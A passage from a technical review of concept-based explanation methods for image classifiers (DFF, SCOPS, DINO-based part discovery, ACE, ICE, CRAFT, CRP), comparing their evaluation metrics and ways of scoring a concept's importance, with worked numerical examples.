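DFF soon became a baseline for methods designed to find parts. *SCOPS* (Hung, Jampani and colleagues, 2019) kept DFF's squared error ‖A − HW‖² but trained a second network to output the coefficients H directly from an image, so a new image doesn't require another factorization. Training a network also allows additional objectives that reward compact parts, dissimilar concept vectors, and parts that move with the image when it is shifted or rotated.

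Hung and colleagues did not report the IoU for individual parts, because a part can be consistent without being one that annotators marked. They used the centres of the parts to predict landmarks on faces, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. With eight parts, the average error was 31.3% of the distance between the eyes for DFF and 15.0% for SCOPS. Training SCOPS on only the reconstruction error, a term taken from DFF, gave 23.5%, and training it without that term gave 28.5%. The reconstruction error was thus the most useful single objective, but the others were needed to reach 15.0%.

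*Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (Choudhury, Laina and colleagues, 2021) shows that the landmark test is a poor measure of parts. The evidence comes from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled points such as the beak and throat. For the first bird species, predicting all the points from the true position of the throat gave an error of 16.4%, compared with 18.5% for SCOPS and 22.4% for DFF. A method could therefore beat both by finding one part well and placing the others at random.

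They proposed two other measures that don't require naming the factors or matching the number of labelled parts. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a pixel's discovered part reveals about its labelled part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the discovered and labelled parts agree on whether two pixels belong together, corrected for chance agreement. Both reach 100% for a perfect match.

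Choudhury and colleagues also ran plain k-means on the object's pixels in PASCAL-Part. Its NMI was between 33% and 44% for the ten classes tested, while DFF's was between 9% and 19%. K-means had a large advantage because it was given the object's outline, while DFF had to separate the object from the background itself. On the birds, when they scored only the labelled points on the object, the gap was much smaller, with 34.9% for k-means and 32.4% for DFF. These results don't support the idea that NMF is especially good at finding parts, though they also don't show that k-means is the better way to group activations.

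The biggest change since then has been in the networks that supply the activations. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. Its deep layers keep a finer spatial grid than those of a convolutional network. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) describes a method that clusters DINO's patch vectors with k-means, first to separate objects from background and then to divide the objects into parts.

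The training objective mattered as well as the architecture. In a plot of patch vectors from 50 animal photographs, DINO's vectors grouped mainly by body part, across different animals. When the same transformer architecture was trained on ImageNet labels, its vectors grouped mostly by animal class.

*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MPAE, which hides most of an image and learns part vectors that help to restore the missing patches. This encourages the parts to follow visible edges. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) dealt with blurred boundaries without further training. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues found that 21.9% of the patches on objects contained pixels from more than one part, and that patches near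 a boundary were harder to assign. Their method, Part-DINO, divides the object along edges in the photograph, then averages the DINO vectors within each region and clusters the averages.

The table gives published scores on CUB with four parts, measured over the whole image.

| Method | Year | Source of the activations | NMI (%) | ARI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | 2018 | ImageNet classifier | 25.9 | 12.4 |
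| SCOPS | 2019 | ImageNet classifier | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Contrastive reconstruction | 2021 | ImageNet classifier | 43.5 | 19.6 |
| K-means on DINO | 2021 | self-supervised transformer | 31.2 | 11.2 |
| MPAE | 2025 | self-supervised transformer | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| Part-DINO | 2026 | self-supervised transformer | 53.9 | 23.0 |

The newer methods are clearly better at this task, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of replacing NMF, because the networks changed too. The methods also used different additional inputs; Part-DINO, for instance, gets the object's outline from a separate segmentation model. With 16 parts, MPAE reaches an NMI of 79.0%, compared with 65.5% for Part-DINO. On the more varied PartImageNet Segmentation images with eight parts, Part-DINO is slightly ahead on both measures. Part-DINO users still have to choose the number of parts in advance, as DFF users do.

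NMI and ARI also have weaknesses. Rawlekar and colleagues note that NMI favours many small, pure clusters, while ARI penalises such fragmentation. More seriously, both scores rose when Xia and colleagues removed the training objective that keeps MPAE's parts distinct, even though in some cases the model then outlined the whole object instead of finding parts. On PartImageNet Segmentation with eight parts, NMI rose from 33.5% to 55.7% and ARI from 65.1% to 76.5%.

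Newer self-supervised networks don't always give better regions either. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2, the successor to DINO, fails at locating whole objects, partly because of artefacts in its activations, and that DINOv3 beats both predecessors. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) finds that DINOv3 still has a problem. Scaling down 62 activation directions in a mid-sized DINOv2, or 13 in a DINOv3 of the same size, improved object location, but scaling down random directions did not. So a few strong directions can hide objects that the network does represent. These tests can't be compared directly with DFF's 42.87%, because the procedure in *DINOv3* looks for objects in one image at a time, while DFF received sets of images that shared a class.

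### Good part maps without a classifier

IoU, NMI and ARI all compare a division of the image with human labels, and none of them uses a class score. DINO is trained without class labels and does not output class logits, yet its activations can be grouped into recognisable parts. Finding a "head" factor in a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises animals by their heads.

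The factor for people in the motorbike images would have the same IoU whether the network's head raised the "motorbike" score in response to a rider, lowered it, or left it unchanged. Riders appear in 60% of the images, so a network could well have learned to rely on them, but only an intervention on the activations could show whether it did.

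## How do later methods find the concepts behind one class?

DFF finds patterns that recur in whatever images the analyst supplies, but it doesn't relate them to any class. The later methods ACE, ICE and CRAFT explain how a classifier recognises a single class, such as police vans. They take images from that class, extract concepts from the activations, and estimate how much each concept affects the class score. Each was designed to fix a fault in earlier methods. Concept Relevance Propagation instead treats the network's existing channels as the concepts.

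### ACE clusters pieces of images

An analyst has to collect pictures of a concept to test it with a CAV. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that possible concepts are unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), instead uses pieces cut from images of the class.

They applied ACE to Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, using 50 training images per class. They divided each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments could capture whole objects, and small ones could capture textures and colours. This produced 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class.

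The segments have irregular outlines, but the network needs a rectangular image of a fixed size. ACE therefore enlarges each segment to that size and fills the area around it with uniform grey. The encoder converts each padded segment into activations, and ACE treats segments with similar activations as examples of the same concept. Enlarging the segments helps ACE match patterns of different sizes. In one case, it grouped two car windows although one was twice as big as the other.

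K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments survive this step. ACE also discards clusters that don't represent a common pattern. With 50 images, a cluster survives if it meets one of three conditions:

- its segments come from more than half of the images
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more than 50 of them
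- it has more than 100 segments

The last two conditions must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments. These rules remove clusters whose segments come from a single photograph, such as many similar segments of one patch of grass.

Finally, ACE trains a CAV for each remaining cluster and ranks the concepts by TCAV score, the share of class images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a quicker way to compute CAVs and applies it to ACE's last step.

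For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images of basketball and found jerseys in 48 of them. They also pasted examples of each class's four top concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so it could often recognise these classes without the object's overall shape.

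About 30 people tested whether ACE's concepts were coherent by trying to spot the odd one out among six image segments, five of which showed the same concept. They succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. People agreed less on what to call ACE's concepts. When asked to describe one in a single word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

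ACE can also return several concepts that look like duplicates. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these differently or whether an analyst should merge them.

### ICE keeps a way back to the activations

ACE turns activations into clusters, but it cannot turn the clusters back into activations to check whether the network would still make the same prediction. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) see this as its main fault in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ACE loses information when it discards segments and when it treats every segment in a cluster as equivalent to the centre.

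Their method, ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), doesn't cut up the images. It takes the activations of the last convolutional layer for images of one class, stacks the activation vectors of all positions as rows, and applies NMF:

A = HW + E

E is the residual, the part of A that the factorization does not reconstruct. The factorization is the same as in DFF, but restricted to one class. Zhang and colleagues cite the earlier work by Olah and colleagues but not DFF.

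ICE also multiplies H by W to get approximate activations and passes them through the classifier head. If the logits are close to those from the real activations, the concepts have kept most of the information the head uses. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on CUB, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA's predictions were closest to the original ones, NMF's were nearly as close, and k-means' were furthest. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the real activations with approximate ones lowered accuracy by 2–5% for NMF and PCA.

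This tests the concepts only as a group, so a good result doesn't show that each concept corresponds to something the head uses separately. PCA, for example, did best even though its individual factors are hard to name.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because the rest of a network such as ResNet50 is simple. It averages each channel over all positions, multiplies the averages by the class's weights, and adds a constant b. If v is the list of weights for one class, then

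logit = mean(H)·Wv + mean(E)·v + b

where the means are over positions. Each entry of Wv is the weight of one concept, and it is the same for every image.

In the four-position example, the concept vectors were (2, 0, 1) for fur and (0, 3, 1) for grass, with average coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Suppose the class has weights v = (1, −1, 1) and bias b = 0. The concept weights are then 3 for fur and −2 for grass. Fur adds 1 × 3 = 3 to the logit and grass adds 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which gives a logit of 2. The factorization is exact here, so there is no residual.

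The scale of a concept vector is arbitrary, so the weight of fur could also be 6, but its contribution to the logit would still be 3. At earlier layers, the head is no longer linear, so ICE has to average the slope of the logit over many activations, which gives only an approximation.

Mutahar and Miller (2022) considered numerical weights hard for people to interpret. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, they kept ICE's concepts but replaced its linear model with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that can also show how concepts combine. People found the trees easier to understand than ICE's explanations.

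To display a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average coefficients and highlights the positions where the coefficient is in the upper half of its range. Zhang and colleagues tested these displays on 157 people. Each question showed an image with one concept highlighted, and participants chose the matching concept from five, each illustrated by example images. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

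| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three cases, which supports an impression that Olah and colleagues had reported but not measured. Its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The k-means version clustered grid positions rather than padded segments, so this wasn't a direct comparison with ACE.

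### CRAFT starts from the model's predictions

Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT in response to ACE and ICE. They object that ACE's grey filling can distort the activations, that each segment can belong to only one cluster, and that removing outliers may lose information. Both methods also require the analyst to choose one layer in advance.

To explain the class "shovel", CRAFT collects the images that the model classifies as shovels, whatever they really show. This set includes the astronaut on the moon, which a set chosen by true label would leave out. If the model often mistakes people in padded trousers for shovels, those mistakes can help reveal the pattern behind them. A set chosen by true label would also include shovels that the model failed to recognise, and their activations might lack the patterns that normally lead to this prediction. However, because CRAFT leaves those shovels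 out, its set can't show what they lacked.

CRAFT then cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Unlike ACE's segments, the crops need no grey filling. Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks can handle crops because training often includes them. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, so each crop becomes one row of A. NMF then gives A ≈ HW, with k = 25 in all the paper's experiments. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that have the highest coefficients for it.

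To find the same concepts in a new image x, CRAFT keeps W fixed and looks for the list of coefficients u that solves

minimise ½‖g(x) − uW‖² subject to u ≥ 0

where g(x) is the image's pooled activation vector. This is a non-negative least squares problem.

Suppose W contains the fur and grass vectors, and a smooth brown surface has the activation vector (3, 0, 0). Without the constraint, the best coefficients would be about 1.22 for fur and −0.12 for grass, because subtracting some grass cancels part of the texture in the fur vector. With the constraint, they are 1.2 and 0, which fits slightly worse but keeps a negative amount of grass out of the explanation.

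When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" reflected mainly the colours of the crops. CRAFT's usual concepts therefore depend on what the network has learned, although the test doesn't show that the head uses them. CRAFT estimates the concepts' effect on the class score with Sobol indices, which measure how much the score varies when the coefficients change.

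### Does ICE separate grass at the top from grass at the bottom?

Fel and colleagues also criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a location. They say it treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts.

The factorization can't make this distinction by itself because ICE, like DFF, doesn't use the location of each activation vector in the image. If two patches of grass have the same activation vector, the same coefficients fit both. The objection would apply if each image were a single row with a separate entry for every channel at every position, similar to how Lee and Seung represented each face photograph as a single vector.

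The encoder, however, may give the two patches different activation vectors. Deep activations also depend on the surroundings, so the sky may affect those for grass near the horizon, and an animal's legs may affect those for grass at the bottom. Convolutional layers also usually add a border of zeros around the grid, which can change the activations near the edges. ICE could therefore separate the patches, but the difference would come from the network, not the factorization.

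CRAFT is probably less sensitive to position than ICE, because random crops move the grass around and pooling averages over the grid, but Fel and colleagues don't report a measurement comparing the two on this. Averaging also makes it harder to separate patterns that occur together. If every crop contained fur and grass in the same proportions, all the rows of A would be multiples of one vector, and a single concept would reconstruct them. ICE could still separate fur from grass using positions that contain only one of them.

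### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts are hard to name because their top crops show several different things. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the classifier gradually merging the activations of images in the same class, which blends separate patterns in the last layers. These patterns may still be separate in an earlier layer.

When a concept is unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and applies NMF again. The new concept vectors represent sub-concepts, which the analyst can split further in the same way. In a user study, people usually thought a crop fit its sub-concept better than the original concept.

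This makes the first choice of layer less important, but the analyst still has to decide which concepts to split and which earlier layer to use. The 10% rule also selects the same number of crops no matter how common the concept is. If only 40 of the 2,000 crops contain it, most of the 200 selected will show something else. If 1,000 contain it, the rule leaves out 800 of them.

### From a concept back to the pixels

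DFF and ICE produce a heat map by arranging a concept's coefficients on the grid. CRAFT has only one coefficient per concept for each crop or image because it averages over positions first. To locate the concept, it applies an attribution method to the coefficient instead of the class score. Many such methods require the rate at which the coefficient changes as each pixel changes.

The encoder is a sequence of ordinary calculations, so a computer can find the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel. The coefficients are harder, because they come from a search for the best solution and not from a direct formula. The implicit function theorem provides a way around this. The best coefficients u for an activation vector a have to satisfy certain conditions, which we can write as F(u, a) = 0. When a changes slightly, u has to change by just enough to keep the conditions true.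 Therefore

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

provided that the inverse exists. The formula uses only the final solution, so the computer doesn't have to retrace the steps of the search.

For the smooth brown surface, only the fur coefficient u is positive. At the best solution, the remaining error has no overlap with the fur vector (2, 0, 1), which gives the condition

F(u, a) = 5u − (2a₁ + a₃) = 0

where a₁ and a₃ are the brown and texture activations. The derivative of F is 5 with respect to u and −(2, 0, 1) with respect to a. The formula then gives (2, 0, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0, 0.2). Raising the brown activation by 0.1 thus raises the fur coefficient by 0.04, and raising the texture activation by 0.1 raises it by 0.02. Multiplying these rates by the encoder's derivatives gives the effect of each pixel on the fur coefficient.

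The grass coefficient stays at zero until the green activation exceeds 0.4. Below that value its derivative is zero, so a map based on derivatives would be blank for grass. CRAFT accounts for this by including in F the conditions for coefficients at zero. The pseudo-inverse, a standard formula for approximately solving uW = a, does not enforce the constraint and would give wrong derivatives here.

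CRAFT can also use attribution methods that hide parts of the image, solving the least squares problem again each time. In either case, the map shows which pixels raise the coefficient of a concept such as "ski pants", but not whether that concept raises the logit for "shovel".

### Tracing relevance through existing channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP treats each channel as one concept, instead of factorizing the activations, and computes how much that channel contributed to a particular prediction.

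CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with a class's logit and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit i contributes zᵢⱼ to the weighted sum zⱼ of unit j in the next layer, it receives the same fraction of that unit's relevance:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

If unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels, whose relevances form an ordinary attribution map.

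To get a map for one channel, CRP sets the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero and then continues backwards. The values in the map add up to the channel's share of the logit. In the fur and grass example, ICE divided the logit of 2 exactly into 3 for fur and −1 for grass. CRP would also divide it exactly, but by channel, into 2 for brown, −1.5 for green and 1.5 for texture.

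With CRP, Achtibat and colleagues also interpret a channel by showing the images in which it was most relevant to a chosen class. The usual approach is to show the images that activate the channel most, but an image can do so without the channel affecting the prediction. For the ImageNet class "safe", a group of channels in VGG-16 appeared to detect white strokes when judged by activation, but relevance showed that they detected strokes in written characters, including a watermark on some of the photographs. One of them was also relevant to classes such as "whistle" and "can opener", where it again responded to watermarks, and to pumas, where it responded to whiskers.

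They then zeroed the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The watermark had helped the network recognise the safe, but the network didn't depend on it for the correct answer.

The main weakness of CRP is its assumption that each channel stands for one concept. Fong and Vedaldi had found that combinations of channels usually match human concepts better, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. But combining channels can also hide differences between them. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed. Because these channels are active in similar places, factorizing the activations might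 merge them into one "buttons" concept and lose the distinction that the head uses.

### How the methods compare

Fel later described concept extraction as dictionary learning, in which k-means and NMF are two ways to find concept vectors. The table compares the methods, with DFF for reference.

| Method | Unit analysed | Decomposition | Layer | How it locates a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | grid position | NMF | analyst's choice | coefficients laid over the image |
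| ACE | padded image segment | k-means, then removal of outliers | analyst's choice | outline of the segment |
| ICE | grid position | NMF | usually the last convolutional layer | coefficients laid over the image |
| CRAFT | random crop, pooled over positions | NMF, repeated for unclear concepts | a late layer, then earlier ones | attribution map of the coefficient |
| CRP | channel | none | analyst's choice | relevance traced back to the pixels |

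The methods also differ in when they use the classifier head. If two classifiers share an encoder but have different heads, ACE and ICE, like DFF, would extract the same concepts from both, apart from random variation between runs. Only the importance scores would differ. CRAFT could extract different concepts because the two heads may assign different images to the class. CRP would use the same channels for both classifiers but could give those channels different relevance.

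## How is a concept's effect on the decision measured?

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all score the importance of their concepts, but they calculate the scores differently. The difficulty of the calculation depends mainly on the classifier's head. If the head is linear, an analyst can calculate each concept's effect exactly. Other heads require estimates, and the linear case is a useful check on those estimates.

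### The exact answer for a linear head

ResNet50 has a linear head after its last convolutional layer. At that layer, ICE's formula splits a class's logit into one term per concept, a term for the residual that the factorization leaves out, and a constant b. The term for concept i, uᵢ(wᵢ·v), is that concept's contribution to the logit. Here uᵢ is the concept's average coefficient in the image, wᵢ is its concept vector, and v is the vector of the class's weights.

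In the four-position image, the average coefficients were 1 for fur and 0.5 for grass. Suppose a class has weights v = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0, so that brown raises its logit, green lowers it and texture has no effect. The fur vector (2, 0, 1) then has a weight of 2 and the grass vector (0, 3, 1) a weight of −3. Fur contributes 1 × 2 = +2 and grass 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, which gives a logit of 0.5.

The factorization is exact here, so the residual contributes nothing to the logit. With k = 1, fur and grass merge into one concept, which contributes about +0.78, and the residual contributes about −0.28. The concept's contribution alone therefore overestimates the logit by more than half. A residual with a small squared error can still contribute a large share of the logit if it lies in channels with large weights.

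A contribution also concerns only one class. If fur adds 2 to the logit for "dog" and 3 to the logit for "wolf", it makes the network more likely to choose "wolf" over "dog". To explain why the network chose one class over another, the analyst can use the difference between the two classes' weights as v. Fur then contributes 2 − 3 = −1 to the difference between the "dog" and "wolf" logits.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a similar sum for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Its faithfulness test subtracts the largest concept contributions from a score rebuilt from the concepts and measures the drop. By definition, the drop equals the sum of the subtracted contributions, so the test can't show whether they describe CLIP's original score.

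### Slopes and the TCAV score

When the head has non-linear layers, the effect of a concept depends on what else is in the image. One way to estimate it is to measure how fast the logit changes as the activations move slightly along the concept vector. This slope is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a)·w

where h gives the class's logit, a is the image's activations and w is the concept vector scaled to length 1. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. In two ImageNet classifiers, it confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras.

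A score of 0.5 is neutral, because a meaningless vector is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it. Kim and colleagues therefore check a concept over repeated trainings, using a t-test of whether its average score differs from 0.5. A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the concept consistently lowers the logit.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the slope. If the slope is 0.01 for four images and −5 for a fifth, the score is 0.8, although the average effect is strongly negative. With a linear head, the slope is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. In the example, fur scores 1 and grass 0, and a concept with only a slightly positive weight would also score 1.

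Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of the slope. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on concept explanations, describes a version that averages the slopes over the class's images. In the example, it would give 0.89 for fur and −0.95 for grass. Grass has the steeper slope, but fur contributes more to this image because there is more of it. The slope measures the effect of adding a little more of the concept, so even a zebra picture without visible stripes counts towards the TCAV score for "striped".

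Researchers still use the TCAV score. *ConEx* (2026), for example, uses it to rank the concepts of methods that don't provide importance scores for individual images.

### Removing a concept

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that measuring concept importance is the same problem as making an attribution map, with concept coefficients in place of pixels. Any attribution method can therefore be applied to the function h(uW), which turns an image's coefficients u into a logit.

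The simplest way to account for the amount of a concept is to multiply its coefficient by the slope of the logit with respect to that coefficient. Another method, occlusion, sets the coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls. With a linear head, both methods give the exact contributions, +2 and −1.5.

With other heads, occlusion and slopes can disagree or fail together. Suppose a head recognises cars by wheels or headlights, with a score of min(1, wheels + headlights), and both coefficients are 1. The score is 1, and removing either concept alone leaves it at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero. The slopes are also zero, because the score has reached its maximum. Yet removing both concepts lowers the score to 0.

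Integrated gradients avoids this. It increases all the coefficients together from zero to their actual values, averages each concept's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the concept's coefficient. In the car example, both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each concept gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the score of 1.

### Sobol indices

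CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1 and passes the resulting activations through the head. It repeats this with many sets of random numbers, known as masks, to see how much each concept makes the score vary. If M is the mask, the score is Y = h((u ∘ M)W), and the total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the random numbers except the one for concept i. The numerator is the variance of the score when only concept i changes, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. The denominator is the variance when all the concepts change.

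In the fur and grass example, Y = 2M₁ − 1.5M₂. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so fur contributes 2²/12 to the variance of Y and grass contributes 1.5²/12. Dividing each by their sum gives indices of 4/6.25 = 0.64 for fur and 2.25/6.25 = 0.36 for grass.

These numbers don't show that grass lowers the logit, since they would be the same if grass contributed +1.5. A reader who sees grass listed as the second most important concept for a class could easily conclude that grass counts as evidence for that class. Similarly, a high Sobol index for "ski pants" in the astronaut picture wouldn't show whether the concept raised or lowered the logit for "shovel", but removing the concept would.

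Sobol indices account for concepts that work together. Suppose the score is the product of two coefficients, both equal to 1, so it is high only if both concepts are present. Each concept alone explains 3/7 of the variance, and the remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. Each concept's total index includes the interaction, so each index is 4/7 and the two add up to more than 1.

Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices for CRAFT because the slopes of neural networks are noisy, and become noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. The masks test a concept over its whole range from absent to fully present, whereas a slope describes only a tiny change. Using masks requires many more passes through the head. To limit these passes, CRAFT uses random numbers chosen to cover the range evenly and an estimator that compares masks differing in only one concept.

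### Deletion and insertion curves

To compare importance measures, researchers check how well each one predicts the effect of removing several concepts. For a deletion curve, they set the concepts' coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the concept the measure ranks highest, and record the class score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, and a larger area is better.

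In the example, deleting fur first lowers the logit from 0.5 to −1.5, and deleting grass then raises it to 0. Deleting grass first raises the logit to 2, and deleting fur then lowers it to 0. The areas under these deletion curves are −1.25 and 2.25, so the ranking with fur first scores better because its area is lower.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on a ResNet50, using 100,000 ImageNet images and five random seeds. The Sobol rankings gave steeper deletion and insertion curves. They also did so when the researchers replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorizations, so the advantage doesn't depend on how they extracted the concepts. But TCAV is a weak baseline in late layers, because its scores give little information about the size of a concept's effect.

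*FaCT* (2025) uses networks built so that each concept's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly. Removing concepts in order of these contributions made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than removing them in order of their slopes or Sobol indices. *FaCT* also suggests that measures designed for a few concepts per class may not work as well with a large set of concepts shared by all classes.

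Published scores for these curves are hard to compare, partly because researchers don't always use the same scale. *FACE* (2025) reports deletion scores for which higher is better, with 0.48 for ICE, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.89 for its own method on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. On the usual scale, where lower is better, ICE would be best. The scores also depend on how each method finds its concepts, so they don't isolate the importance measure.

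### Which measures are provably best?

Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that some measures give the best possible deletion and insertion curves when the head is linear. The logit is then a sum of the concepts' contributions, so the best single concept to add is the one with the largest contribution, the best pair is the two with the largest contributions, and so on. Any measure that ranks the concepts by contribution is therefore optimal.

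They show that this holds for coefficient times slope, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Like Sobol indices, RISE uses random masks, but it averages the score over the masks in which the concept is fully present. The table gives the values for the fur and grass example.

| Measure | Fur | Grass | Proven optimal for a linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 | no |
| Slope | 2 | −3 | no |
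| Coefficient times slope | 2 | −1.5 | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1.5 | yes |
| Occlusion | 2 | −1.5 | yes |
| RISE | 1.25 | −0.5 | yes |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.36 | no |

All seven measures rank fur above grass in this example, but their rankings differ in others. A concept with a slope of 3 and a coefficient of 0.1 contributes only 0.3, yet ranking by slope would put it above fur. Sobol indices give the wrong order when the concept with the largest effect has a negative contribution. If fur contributed +1.5 and grass −2, grass would have the higher index, and deleting it first would raise the logit from −0.5 to 1.5. Exact Sobol indices order the concepts correctly when all the contributions are positive.

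The same four measures are also optimal on a third test, which removes random groups of concepts and measures the correlation between the resulting drop in the logit and the sum of the removed concepts' importance scores. All four achieve a perfect correlation. This test is stricter than the curves because it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

The proof takes the concepts as given and applies only where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. It is about the logit computed from the approximate activations HW, so it doesn't cover the residual. For earlier layers, Fel, Boutin and colleagues have only experimental results. Across four blocks of a ResNet50, the eight measures they tested generally became more faithful towards the end of the network. They recommend applying NMF just before the last layer and scoring the concepts with integrated gradients. In that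 layer, multiplying each coefficient by its weight gives the same scores.

### From one image to a whole class

The contributions describe a concept's effect on one image, while TCAV summarizes it over a class. Averaging the contributions over the class can hide opposite effects, because a concept that adds 2 to the logit in half of the images and subtracts 2 in the other half has an average contribution of zero.

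Fel, Boutin and colleagues find the most important concept in each image, then calculate each concept's prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it is. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A concept that looked like a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%.

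Measuring a concept's effect can help explain errors. The network classified an orange as a lemon, apparently because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. However, low reliability doesn't show that a concept caused the errors, since pictures of piled-up fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons.

### Activations that no image produces

Setting a coefficient to zero can create activations that the head would never receive from a real image. Suppose that, in every real image, the coefficient for fur is at least as high as the one for paws, and that the head contains the unit ReLU(paws − fur). This unit outputs zero for every real image. But if the coefficients are 2 for fur and 1 for paws, deleting fur makes the unit output 1. The measured effect of fur then includes the effect of a unit that has no influence on real predictions.

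With a linear head, the arithmetic is correct even for activations that no image could produce. But it doesn't show what would happen if the animal in the photograph had no fur, because something else, such as skin, would appear in its place and could have its own effect.

Approximating activations with concepts can move them away from real ones even before a concept is removed. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the distance from the approximate activations to the nearest real ones. For EfficientNetV2, it was 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for k-means. For the other two networks, the methods differed little. PCA can even produce negative values for activations after a ReLU, which cannot be negative.

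Tests that delete pixels have the same weakness. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to deal with it. One retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, and another fills the gaps with plausible content. Retraining, however, produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

A quicker check is to compare the result with random deletion. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number chosen at random from those with positive contributions. If both cause a similar drop in accuracy, the ranking has little value. A larger drop for the top concepts is better evidence that the ranking is right, although removing them may also produce more unusual activations than removing random ones.

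### Concepts that share credit

Importance scores also depend on how the factorization divides the activations into concepts. Suppose a factorization with a larger k splits fur into two nearly identical concepts that each contribute +1. Fur still contributes +2 in total, and grass still contributes −1.5. But the Sobol indices are now 0.24 for each fur concept and 0.53 for grass, so grass now ranks as the most important concept although the network hasn't changed. The split could just as well have been 1.9 and 0.1, which would make one of the fur concepts look unimportant.

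This could affect real explanations. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, and an analyst who merged them would get a different ranking. Adding up the contributions of similar concepts solves the problem for a linear head, but adding up Sobol indices doesn't. In the example, the indices of the two fur concepts add up to 0.47, compared with 0.64 for the original fur concept.

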